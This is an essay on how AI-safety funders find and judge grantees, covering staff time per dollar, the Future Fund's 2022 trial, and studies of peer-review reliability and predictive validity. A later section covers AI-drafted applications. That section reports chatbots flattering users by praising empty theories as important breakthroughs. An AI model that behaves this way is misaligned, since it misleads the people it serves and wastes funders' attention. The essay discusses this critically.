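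Funders can also evaluate more grants without hiring by spending less time on each one. When a commenter asked why Coefficient Giving did not investigate less thoroughly, Julian Hazell, a grantmaker there, answered that AI safety funders were already doing so. Coefficient Giving now requires active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator for a typical grant. Hiring is harder to speed up because new staff need managers. The recruitment round drew more than 1,500 applications, according to a rejection email that one applicant posted, but Muehlhauser wrote that rounds often end with fewer hires than planned because too few candidates meet the hiring standard.

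This dispute was about whether to expand known organisations or create new ones, and neither option helps a theorist unknown to both funders. Alexander's five organisations all have staff and reputations, and another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of them.

### Hours per million dollars

Published figures give a rough idea of how much staff time grantmaking takes. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, the advert for the same hiring round, reports an average of more than $10 million in grants a year per grantmaker, and more than $50 million for some in their first year. At 1,700 working hours a year, that is fewer than 170 hours per million dollars on average, and fewer than 34 for those first-year grantmakers.

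Those averages mix new grants with renewals. The table below separates the routes, using assumed numbers:

| Route | Staff hours per grant | Money per grant | Hours per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing an existing grantee | 40 | $5M | 8 |
| Expert nomination | 40 | $0.5M | 80 |
| Open call | 60 | $0.6M | 100 |
| New organisation, first grant only | 1,050 | $2M | 525 |
| New organisation, including renewals | 1,110 | $7M | 159 |

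The open-call figure is the 3,022 staff hours of the two-stage call for 800 applicants, plus 600 hours for writing the scope, divided by 60 grants. For each new organisation, staff spend 150 hours finding the gap, 100 specifying the project, 300 finding a founder and 150 shaping the plan. This adds up to 700 hours, but one attempt in three fails, so each success takes an average of 1,050 hours. The last row assumes that staff spend 60 hours reviewing each new organisation and give half of them a further $10 million.

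On these assumptions, a first grant to a new organisation takes about five times as much staff time per dollar as an open call, or about 1.6 times as much once renewals are included. When a funder creates grantees, the staff time per dollar therefore depends heavily on how many of them grow, which the funder will not know for a year or two.

A famous founder can greatly reduce the staff time needed for the search. Tsimerman's grant took 12 days to approve, nine of them working days. Even if two people had worked on nothing else during that time, they would have spent 144 hours, or about 14 hours per million dollars, not counting any work before the first conversation.

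A small grant to a lone theorist takes much more time per dollar. If a $100,000 grant takes 40 hours to judge, that is 400 hours per million dollars, even with no time spent searching. A funder that tries to keep hours per dollar low will drift towards large grants and well-known people, whether or not they have the best ideas. Coefficient Giving's governance call encouraged projects that needed less than $200,000 a year to try other funders first, and Tailwind's grants start at the same amount.

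### The Future Fund's three routes

The nearest thing to a side-by-side trial took place in 2022. The Future Fund, which got its money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders, set out to test different ways of giving money away. It ran an open call, gave budgets to more than 100 regrantors, and let its own staff make grants as well. Nick Beckstead and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, reported on the first four months:

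| Route | Grants | Total | Average grant | AI grants | Staff verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | 69 | $26–27M | about $0.4M | 15 ($5M) | Fine, but less exciting than regranting |
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | about $0.2M | 60 ($11M) | The model they liked most |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | about $2.9M | 1 ($5M) | Much as expected |

The staff thought their other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour as the open call. Regranting also took less than half as much of their time per dollar. Most of the regrants were opportunities the staff would not otherwise have known about, and these seemed about as good as the projects they found in other ways. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down a law firm.

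The open call attracted more than 1,700 applications in three weeks. Reviewers could reject most of them quickly, but the staff spent a lot of time on borderline cases. First reviewers gave 20% of the applications at least six out of ten, and the fund backed 18% of those, or about 61 of the 69 winners. The next 23%, roughly 390 applications, scored at least four but less than six and produced only about five grants. The staff said that if they ran another call, they would try to spend less time on such cases and rely more on outside reviewers.

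Two problems weaken the comparison's support for regranting. A commenter asked whether the staff's estimate of value per hour included regrantors' time, which matters because the fund had shifted much of the searching to them. If a regrantor spends 30 hours on an average regrant of about $185,000, that adds about 160 hours per million dollars. The two routes also funded different things. Staff-led grants totalled $73 million, of which about $29 million went to Longview Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism in two grants. Only one of the 25 staff-led grants was for AI, so the trial provides almost no evidence about staff-led grants for alignment research.

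The open call did lead to a $1.5 million grant for Lionel Levine, a professor at Cornell, to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators in the mathematics department. The staff cited it as a notable example of a project they might not otherwise have considered. It is only one grant, but a funder drawing up a list of missing organisations could easily overlook this kind of proposal.

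The fund partly randomised who received a budget and who could only recommend grants, which could have helped measure what the budgets added. The staff planned a more systematic review after the regranting trial ended in autumn 2022, but FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund's staff resigned, and some grantees never received the money they had expected. Later successes and failures therefore partly reflect the collapse, and the staff's verdicts remain early impressions, formed before they had seen the grants' results.

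### People the funder already knows

A common objection to targeted grantmaking is that funders will find people like those they already know. Muehlhauser replied in a footnote to his post that much of his team's success had come from people outside its immediate networks who went on to build large organisations. He did not name them or give a number.

Further down the thread, Jenna Parr questioned how open the funder's hiring was. Muehlhauser had named four grantmakers to show that his team hires people early in their careers, and she wrote that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Four people are a tiny sample, and they are staff, not grantees. But staff search for the grantees, and colleagues with similar backgrounds probably know many of the same people.

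The two large theory grants of 2026 went to people who were easy to find. Resolution's founders came from UK AISI's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, and from Timaeus, a research group that applies a branch of statistical theory to alignment. They were insiders, though their knowledge of the field is also a good reason to fund them. Tsimerman came from outside the field, but he had just won the Fields Medal and, as Hemmadi reports, had taken leave from the University of Toronto to work on safety at OpenAI.

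An open call does not necessarily attract more outsiders. The Future Fund hoped its call would draw sympathetic founders from neighbouring fields, such as technology entrepreneurs who had read about existential risk, but few applied. Most of the applications that interested the staff came from people already working in the fund's areas or from the effective altruism movement, to which many AI safety funders belong.

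Readers suggested that three weeks was too short for someone outside these circles to hear about the call and develop an idea. One reader who followed both effective altruism and cryptocurrency learned of the fund only in mid-April, after the deadline. The Alignment Project stayed open longer and grouped its problems by discipline, and it did bring in outsiders.

Regranting reached people the Future Fund's staff had not known about. But the fund had looked for regrantors who shared its values, so the people they found could still have been friends of the staff's friends.

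Personal contacts can give funders useful information. A former colleague knows how a theorist reacts when someone finds a flaw in their argument, which a written proposal is unlikely to reveal. This is especially valuable when reviewers cannot judge the idea itself. However, relying on contacts disadvantages people whom nobody in the network has met. When the Future Fund decided not to run another open call for a few months, a commenter said that the call had balanced the private regrantors and asked how the fund would now find newcomers.

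Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* now combines a public call with talent scouts, a bounty for referring successful founders, direct outreach, pitch days and workshops. People unknown to the funder can apply, although it warns that it does not expect to answer every submission. Scouts and bounties extend its network to acquaintances of acquaintances, but may still miss a self-taught theorist with no contacts in the field. The programme is also meant for people who will build organisations, which not every theorist wants to do. To check how far these methods reach, Coefficient Giving could record how it first heard of each founder, including those it turned down, and publish the totals.

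## How far reviewers' scores can be trusted

Most funders ask several experts to score each proposal and then rank the proposals by average score. This ranking is useful only if different reviewers give the same proposal similar scores (inter-rater reliability) and proposals with better scores lead to better research (predictive validity).

Reviewers can agree on scores that don't measure a project's merit. If they simply counted each applicant's publications, they would agree almost perfectly, even if the count had no bearing on the project.

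### Reviewing the same proposals twice

The most direct way to test whether reviewers agree is to repeat a review with new people. Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon published an early test of this kind in 1981. They recruited about four new reviewers for each of 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation, 25 funded and 25 rejected in each of chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The new reviews reversed the foundation's decision in 25% of cases. Coin tosses would have reversed 50%, so the researchers concluded that a proposal's fate depended about half on its content and author and half on chance.

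The new reviewers did not decide what to fund, so the researchers ranked the 50 proposals in each field by each set of reviewers' average scores and counted a reversal when a proposal was in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, objected that this only restates the correlations between the two sets of averages, which were 0.60 to 0.66, more dramatically. The arithmetic supports him, since correlations of that size put 27% to 30% of proposals in different halves if scores follow a bell curve. Still, a funder needs to know how many decisions would change, and a correlation of 0.6 sounds more reassuring than a reversal rate of one in four.

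The problem is worse when few proposals win. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, programme chairs of the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 26% of these papers, while two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on about 35%. Because each committee accepted fewer than a quarter of the papers, each rejected more than half of those the other accepted. When NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, the committees disagreed on about 23%. These are probably the closest large tests to alignment research, much of which uses machine learning, but the reviewers were judging finished papers rather than proposals.

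Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, estimated the role of luck using the scores that panels of 7 to 13 members gave to 2,705 proposals to Australia's medical research council in 2009. To imitate a slightly different panel, they drew scores for each proposal at random from its panel's own scores, allowing repeats, and checked whether the proposal still ranked above the funding line.

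Only 9% of the proposals were above the line in every draw, 61% never were, and 29% were above it in some draws but not others. Of the 620 proposals that the council had funded, 59% fell below the line in some draws. Some of these may have fallen below it only rarely, so 59% is not the chance that a funded proposal would have lost its grant. However, panel members had heard the same discussion, often led by one or two assigned spokespeople, so their scores were not independent. Graves and his co-authors expected two separate panels to differ more.

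### How many reviewers a funder needs

Adding reviewers helps because some of their errors cancel out. In the simplest statistical model, each score is the sum of an average score, an amount that reflects the proposal's quality, and an error. The reliability of one review, *r*, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals:

*r* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²),

where *τ*² is the variance between proposals and *σ*² is the variance of the errors. It is also the expected correlation between two reviewers of the same proposal. Averaging the scores of *k* independent reviewers divides the error variance by *k*, which leads to the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of the average, *R*:

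*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

In recent UK grant rounds, the average correlation between two reviewers' scores was 0.24, according to *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026). At that level of agreement, three reviewers have a combined reliability of about 0.49, and a funder would need about 13 to reach 0.8. The correlation between members of the final panels was 0.38, which would reduce the number needed to about seven. That is probably too few, because the panel members had already seen the reviewers' scores and so were not independent.

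Suppose three reviewers had scored each of the Alignment Project's 800 or so applications, and the 101 with the best averages had made the shortlist. If scores follow a bell curve and these averages have a reliability of 0.49, a second set of three reviewers would have picked only about 35 of the same applications. Chance alone would produce an overlap of 13. With 13 reviewers per application, reliability would rise to 0.8 and the overlap to about 59, but luck would still decide many places on the shortlist.

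The earlier two-stage example allowed one hour for reading each expression of interest. If that hour covers three readers, adding those extra reviewers to make 13 would bring the reading time for 800 applications to about 3,470 hours, more than the staff time for the entire call. A funder could use the extra reviewers only for large grants. Graves and his co-authors estimated that enlarging Australian panels to 11 members cost about A$18,500 for each additional decision the panel could make with reasonable statistical confidence, or 3% of the average grant.

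### Why published estimates differ

The most discouraging well-known result comes from Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They asked 43 experienced reviewers to assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and found no agreement among the reviewers. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

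But all 25 applications had won funding, either at the first attempt or after revision. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) described the resulting restricted-range problem: if every proposal is good, *τ*² is small and *r* falls towards zero, even if reviewers make no larger errors than usual. In a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications of all qualities, they found a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for three. When they kept only the best-scoring two-thirds or so, the estimate fell to zero.

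Their demonstration somewhat overstates the effect because they chose the best proposals using the same scores whose agreement they then measured. This removes more of the variation than choosing by a separate review, which the applications in the 2018 study had gone through. The 2018 result is therefore weak evidence about a whole pool of applications, but better evidence that reviewers struggle to rank the good ones. It is also imprecise because the study covered only 25 applications, and the true reliability could have been as high as 0.14.

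*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) used far more reviews of each proposal. In its data, 412 scientists scored 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each. Reliability was only 0.2 with three reviewers, and reaching 0.5 took 12. NIH had eventually funded all 48 proposals, half of them only after revision, so the range was again restricted, though less severely than if all had been funded at the first attempt.

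*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the newest large study, started from 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the three to five reviews that applications typically received raised it to 0.50–0.65.

The table shows these estimates on the same scale, with gaps filled using the Spearman-Brown formula. For the 1981 study, the formula is applied in reverse to a typical correlation of 0.62 between averages of four reviewers' scores.

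| Study | Proposals | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Reviewers needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erosheva and colleagues | 72 biomedical, all qualities | 0.37 | 0.64 | 7 |
| Erosheva and colleagues | 2,076 NIH, all qualities | 0.34 | 0.61 | 8 |
| Cole, Cole and Simon | 150 National Science Foundation | 0.29 | 0.55 | 10 |
| Hesselberg and colleagues | Four Norwegian funders | 0.18–0.29 | 0.40–0.55 | 10–19 |
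| Thelwall and colleagues | Recent UK rounds | 0.24 | 0.49 | 13 |
| Forscher and colleagues | 48 NIH, all eventually funded | 0.08 | 0.20 | 48 |

A reliability of 0.2 to 0.35 for one reviewer is a reasonable guess for an ordinary pool of proposals. Some studies report much better agreement because they measure something else. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found very high agreement among reviewers of a European fellowship and training programme. They measured how many points apart the scores were, and reviewers who give almost everything a high mark will always be close together. This measure can be misleading. Reviewers for one of the Norwegian funders had the closest scores of the four on average, but the lowest reliability, because they gave most proposals similar scores.

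Training or replacing harsh reviewers would do little to reduce disagreement. In the Norwegian data, the stable habits of individual reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, and adjusting every score for its reviewer's leniency would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers responded to particular proposals. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, though the researchers had predicted the opposite. Experts may notice more things to argue about, or funders may send them the hardest cases.

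Forscher and his colleagues found that reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because they could count past grants and papers. Agreement was particularly poor about a project's significance, where it would take 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of even 0.5. Giving more weight to track records would therefore make a funder's ranking more consistent, but not necessarily better.

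### What discussion adds

Many funders bring reviewers together to discuss their scores. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, set up four mock NIH panels with 42 reviewers in total and gave them overlapping sets of applications from a pool of 25. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

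| | Before discussion | Assigned reviewers, after discussion | Whole panel, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within a panel | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Agreement between panels | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

Scores became more similar within each panel but differed more between panels. On a scale from 10 (best) to 90 (worst), one application received final scores of 20, 29 and 50 from the first three panels. The fourth panel ranked it too low to discuss.

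Video recordings suggest one reason. Panels spent some time working out what the numbers meant, and they reached different answers. In one meeting, all three assigned reviewers gave an application a 4. The chair said this was a very good score for a proposal with such serious problems, and all three changed it to the worse score of 5. Another panel gave the same application the equivalent of a 3.

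Only 12 applications went to discussion in two or more panels, so the fall in agreement between panels is uncertain. But other research also gives little reason to think discussion makes decisions more repeatable. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes a Finnish experiment in which two panels scored the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores after their meetings agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores. In a larger set of panels, discussion moved about one application in ten across a likely funding line, more often down than up.

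Discussion can still help, because a reviewer may explain a proof that the others misunderstood, and one such correction could be more useful than several extra scores. But a funder cannot take agreement at the end of a meeting as evidence that the panel is right. It should keep the scores from before the meeting and record why any reviewer changed theirs, since a new fact about the proposal is a better reason to change a score than a remark about what a 4 means.

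### Do better scores lead to better research?

Agreement between reviewers limits how well their scores can predict anything. In the model above, the correlation between an average score and any later result cannot be higher than the square root of *R*. If three reviewers' average score has a reliability of 0.49, its correlation with a later result can be at most 0.7. Even a perfectly reliable score may be uncorrelated with later results.

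The strongest evidence for peer review comes from Li and Agha (2015), who studied more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, grants whose scores were one standard deviation worse received 15% fewer citations and led to 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the top 20%. They argued that NIH now rarely funds anything below that level, so a funder mostly needs to know whether scores can separate good proposals from one another. Scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. In random pairs of one grant with above-median citations and one with below-median citations, the more cited grant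 had the better score only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

Lauer and colleagues (2015) got a similar result from 6,873 grants for heart, lung and blood research. Wang reports that the equivalent figure for predicting whether a grant would produce a paper among the most cited 10% was 52%.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. In Fang and his co-authors' own analysis, each percentage point of worse ranking went with 9.6 fewer citations on average. A ten-point difference therefore went with 96 fewer citations, which is large given that the median grant had about 128. The score still explained very little of the variation in citations, because grants with the same score had very different results. A funder choosing between two good proposals learns almost nothing from a small difference in scores,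 but one making hundreds of grants could gain from the average difference. Part of that difference may not come from reviewers' judgment, though. Grants with the very best scores did especially well, and newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations.

All three studies also share the weakness of including only grants that NIH funded. Lindner and Nakamura (2015) argued in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* that such studies cannot properly test how well scores predict results. Both worked at the centre that runs most NIH peer review, so they had an interest in the answer, but their statistical point is sound. In their example, scores on a test for choosing trainee pilots had a correlation of 0.64 with success in training when everyone was admitted, but only 0.18 among the 13% with the best scores.

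The usual formula for this effect is

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²),

where *r* is now the correlation between scores and results among all applicants, *r*′ is the correlation among those funded, and *u* is the spread of scores among those funded divided by the spread among everyone. If scores follow a bell curve and the funder takes the top 17%, as NIH did in the data Lindner and Nakamura used, *u* is about 0.45. A true correlation of 0.4 would then look like 0.19.

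Applying the same method in reverse to Fang and his co-authors' result raises the share of variation explained from about 1% to between 3% and 4%. This suggests that restricted range does not fully explain the weak prediction. But the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that results improve steadily with scores across the whole range, which nobody can check without knowing what the rejected projects would have achieved.

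Lindner and Nakamura found two further distortions that are harder to correct. About 15% of the funded applications had worse scores than others that NIH rejected. Staff chose these applications, presumably because they saw something the scores didn't reflect, so their success is weak evidence about other proposals with the same scores. Staff also negotiated changes to projects before funding them, especially those with weaker scores, so the scores for those projects rate the original plans rather than the ones carried out.

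During the economic stimulus after the 2008 financial crisis, one NIH institute funded 165 grants that would normally have missed out, alongside 458 that met the usual standard. Wang reports that the two groups had similar citation impact per million dollars, even though the extra grants were shorter and smaller. This suggests that the usual funding cutoff did not separate good projects from bad ones. But a real difference may have gone undetected, and we can't tell from these grants what the weakest proposals would have achieved.

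Wang's own data avoid part of the problem, because rejected conference papers often appear elsewhere and are cited. He compared ways of choosing among 10,625 papers that another machine learning conference had rejected, mainly to test rules that let a single enthusiastic reviewer override a panel. Papers with the best average scores later received more citations than papers picked at random, so reviewers' averages carried some information even among rejected work. However, Wang could verify later citations for only about 70% of the papers, and authors may have improved their papers before publishing them.

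Reviewers seem better at recognising weak proposals than at ordering strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed 81% to 82% of the time on whether poorer applications were fundable, but only 33% to 35% of the time for the best ones. The difference arises partly because few applications met the standard, and two reviewers who reject most applications will often reject the same ones by chance.

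### What probably carries over to alignment

None of these studies tested proposals for alignment research, so we can only infer how their results apply to it. Evidence from other subjects doesn't clearly show that reviewers disagree more in pre-paradigmatic fields. In the 1981 study, the two sets of reviewers in solid-state physics, which clearly has a paradigm, agreed slightly less than those in economics. The Norwegian data did show the most disagreement in the humanities and the least in mathematics and natural sciences, but the gap was only 13% of the average disagreement and came almost entirely from one funder.

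Alignment reviewers may therefore disagree only a little more than physicists do. But their disagreements could have different causes, which would make averaging less useful. The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that reviewers are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. Thelwall and his colleagues note, however, that in a field with competing paradigms, a proposal's score may depend substantially on whether it fits the reviewer's beliefs.

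Suppose alignment has two schools of thought, and two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.5 if the reviewers belong to the same school and zero if they don't. A panel of four from either school would have a high apparent reliability of 0.8, but the two schools' panels would produce unrelated rankings. The scores of two panels with two members from each school would have a correlation of about 0.67. A mixed panel looks less reliable than a single-school panel, but its decisions depend much less on which school the funder happened to ask.

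A mixed panel has its own drawback, because a proposal that one school loves and the other dismisses gets a mediocre average. Hill, in *peer review agreement*, discusses Lee's argument that reviewers can legitimately disagree and that turning their assessments into numbers too early throws away information. Harnad likewise thought some disagreement was healthy for science. An alignment funder could ask reviewers to score competence and importance separately, and record which approaches to alignment each reviewer finds promising. This would help the funder distinguish a low importance score from someone who rejects the applicant's whole approach from an error that reviewers of both schools have found.

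The number of qualified people is another constraint. A medical funder that wants 13 reviewers can probably find them if it is willing to pay. It may be hard to find 13 people for an agent foundations proposal who understand the mathematics, have no conflict of interest and are free that month. Adding less qualified reviewers could make the average score less accurate if they all misunderstand the idea in the same way, because averaging does not remove a shared error.

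Predictive validity is even harder to establish, because alignment researchers have no agreed outcome for scores to predict. Lindner and Nakamura argued that citations are a poor measure even in medicine. In alignment, citations may mainly reflect which school of thought is larger, or which work is useful for building more capable systems. For empirical projects, a funder could ask reviewers to predict narrower outcomes, such as whether a method will work on a larger model or whether another team will adopt it. For conceptual research, the people who later judge whether it succeeded may belong to the same small group whose scores the funder wanted to test.

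Funders can at least measure how much reviewers agree. A funder with 800 applications could send a random 80 to a second, independent set of reviewers, which would take 80 hours at an hour per application. If the true correlation between the two sets of scores were 0.49, the estimate would usually fall within about 0.17 of it. The funder would then know roughly how many of its decisions depended on which reviewers it had asked.

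## Handling AI-drafted applications

Most of the evidence on reviewers' scores comes from proposals that people wrote themselves. A language model can now draft a fluent proposal in minutes. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can also look up a funder's criteria and past grants, write an application and submit it.

### More applications, and fewer bad ones

Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon, director of the Research on Research Institute, collected application numbers from 12 multidisciplinary research funders. According to the institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, applications were 17% higher in 2024 than in 2022, and 57% higher in 2025 than in 2022. The growth to 2025 ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. If both comparisons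 cover the same funders, applications rose by about a third in 2025 alone.

A 57% increase would have raised the Alignment Project's applications from 800 to about 1,260. At an hour per application, reviewers would have spent 456 more hours reading, and the success rate with 60 grants would have fallen from 7.5% to 4.8%.

The growth began soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Wilsdon thinks AI probably explains a significant part of it. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* (Bulla and Mikula, 2026) reports that only about 5% of proposals for Marie Curie fellowships now fall below the quality threshold of 70%, compared with about 20% in earlier years. The EU received 10,360 proposals in 2024 and 17,066 in 2025 (European Commission, *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals*, 2025). If about 20% still fell below the threshold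 in 2024, the number above it nearly doubled in a year, from about 8,300 to 16,200. In 2025 the EU had money for only 1,610 fellowships and turned down some proposals that scored 97 out of 100, Science|Business reported in *"Coin toss" competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded*.

Other things changed besides AI. The EU had been advertising the fellowships to researchers worldwide in response to American science cuts, and Science|Business's *Success rates for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are set to dip below 10%* gives this as the likely reason for the surge in applications. Strong applicants from the US could also have raised the scores. The 142% increase may also have started from an unusually low base. Research Professional News' *Applications fall after eligibility range was narrowed due to record interest* reports that applications had earlier fallen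 to a record low after the EU narrowed eligibility.

Some of the pressure on funders also predates ChatGPT. Applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. When fewer proposals win funding, more applicants have rejected ones to resubmit. Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026) reports that Rees and Wilsdon accept they cannot yet pinpoint AI's share of the growth.

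### What goes with heavier AI use

*The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of AI in grant proposals. It covers all the proposals that two large American universities sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for projects starting between 2021 and 2025, including the rejected ones, which outsiders rarely see. It also covers the public abstracts of all the grants the two agencies made over the same period.

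To estimate how much AI had contributed to an abstract, they first had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rewrite abstracts from 2021, when few researchers used such tools. This gave them two sets of word frequencies, *P* for human writing and *Q* for AI writing. They could then treat a later abstract as a mixture,

(1 − *α*)*P* + *αQ*,

and find the value of *α* that best fitted its words. Roughly, *α* is the share of sentences that AI wrote or changed. It was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. From 2023 onwards, individual abstracts clustered in two groups, one with an *α* near zero and the other at around 10% to 15%.

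The researchers also measured how distinctive each project was. They used a language model to represent the meaning of each abstract as a list of numbers, then calculated its average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before. They compared each applicant's proposals with that person's other proposals, so stable differences between applicants, such as talent, could not explain the results. The table shows how abstracts with high AI use (the 75th percentile) differed from those with low use (the 25th).

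| | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals from the two universities | about 1,600 | about 4,100 |
| Public grants | about 57,000 | about 74,000 |
| Distinctiveness of funded projects | about 5 percentile points lower | about 4 percentile points lower |
| Chance of winning a grant | no clear difference | about 4 percentage points higher |
| Papers from each grant | no clear difference | about 5% more |
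| Highly cited papers | no clear difference | no clear difference |

AI's uniform writing style does not seem to explain the lower distinctiveness. Qian and colleagues found that AI-rewritten versions of the 2021 abstracts were almost exactly as distinctive as the originals. Researchers who used more AI mostly stayed within their usual subjects, but their projects were closer to what the agency had recently funded.

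These are associations, and Qian and colleagues warn against reading them as effects of AI. A researcher might write a bold proposal by hand and leave a routine one to AI. The kind of project would explain the lower distinctiveness and, at an agency that prefers safe projects, the higher success rate. The study also covers proposals from only two universities, and the grants had only a year or two to produce papers. The NSF sample was less than half the size of the NIH one, so the study could have missed a small difference in success there. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* mentions NIH's preference for strong preliminary results as one possible reason for the difference between the agencies, but nobody has tested it.

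If AI pulls proposals towards what funders already support, that is a bigger problem for an alignment funder seeking new ideas than for one that mainly wants competent experiments. Alignment funders have fewer past grants for AI to imitate, but they publish essays about what they like and long lists of research areas.

### What polished prose used to show

In Gross and Bergstrom's model of grant competitions, a strong proposal is evidence of a good idea because good ideas take less effort to write up well. If AI cut everyone's effort by the same proportion, applicants could compete by writing even stronger proposals, and the best ideas would still win. But there is a limit to how good a proposal can get, and Rees said at a webinar for European universities that AI raises the quality floor while the ceiling stays the same, according to Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose 'existential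 threat' to how grants are awarded* (2026). Once people with weak ideas can also reach the ceiling with little effort, reviewers can't tell weak ideas from good ones by the writing.

Writing an application also used to help applicants, who could find holes in their theories by working out how to explain them. They may miss those holes if they ask AI for the explanation. A funder can therefore receive a clear account of an idea that the applicant doesn't understand.

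Applicants gain a lot from drafting with AI. They save time they could spend on research, and people who write poor English no longer depend on reviewers to overlook it. An outsider who has never seen a successful application can ask AI what one normally contains. Polish was never a very fair test of an idea, and it favoured people with experienced colleagues to edit their drafts.

Max Harms, the sole manager of the Corrigibility Research Fund, counts AI-sounding prose against applicants. The fund supports work on making AI systems that willingly accept human correction. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* (Harms, 2026) lists six reasons why someone might submit an application that AI has obviously written. Two are fairly innocent: the applicant isn't fluent in English or is too busy doing science. The others are that the applicant lacks motivation, cannot write anything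 better, cannot see how bad the text is, or has told an AI agent to get money. Harms does not mind AI help if the result reads like the work of a human expert. Harms admits that the policy hurts brilliant outsiders but sees no way around it.

Suppose 10% of applicants are promising, and 20% of promising applicants and 60% of the rest send AI-sounding applications. An AI-sounding application would then have a 3.6% chance of coming from a promising applicant, compared with 18% for any other application, so the prose is a useful clue. But a funder who rejected every AI-sounding application would lose a fifth of the promising applicants, and probably a larger share of the promising outsiders and non-native speakers.

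### Breakthroughs that aren't real

Some people send funders empty ideas in good faith. Over a long conversation, a chatbot may praise someone's theory, add equations and code, and assure them that it is an important discovery. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) is a guide by a LessWrong user for people in this position. The supposed breakthroughs are often in AI, mathematics, physics or consciousness. They tend to combine several fields and use new terminology, and the people proposing them have usually not published in the area.

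Alignment attracts many ideas that an AI's flattery has encouraged. LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers publish and argue, has a rejection category for posts whose authors seem to have fallen for such flattery. In 2025, Scott Alexander told ACX Grants applicants that a few of them were suffering from "LLM psychosis" and should get help. Funders can't easily screen out these applications because a good outsider may also have no publications, draw on several fields and invent new terms.

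The guide suggests showing the idea to a different AI model with no memory of the earlier conversations, without saying whose idea it is. The author should decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer. If the idea holds up, the author should then turn it into a specific, quantitative hypothesis, publish a prediction and run an experiment that could prove it wrong.

A commenter objected that plenty of real science has no hypothesis or experiment of this kind, such as finding a simpler way to derive what an existing theory already predicts. The commenter would instead ask whether the person knows the state of the art and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. Eggsyntax mostly agreed, but worried that people who had been fooled would assume their own theory was one of the exceptions.

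The commenter is right about alignment theory, since much of agent foundations would fail the experimental test. A funder who relied on that test would reject serious theorists along with the deluded ones. A better first test is probably to ask applicants for the closest existing result and exactly where their idea departs from it. Applicants can use AI to help answer this too, but a specialist can fairly easily spot a wrong answer. Eggsyntax also points out that using AI does not make an idea wrong.

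### Limiting how often people apply

Since September 2025, NIH has accepted no more than six applications a year from any one principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project. In its notice of the policy, NIH (2025) reported that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. But only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025). A cap limits the few people who submit many applications, but it doesn't prevent an increase in the total when thousands of people each submit one more than they used to. To enforce a cap, an alignment funder that accepts applications from people without an employer would also have to check that one person wasn't applying under several names.

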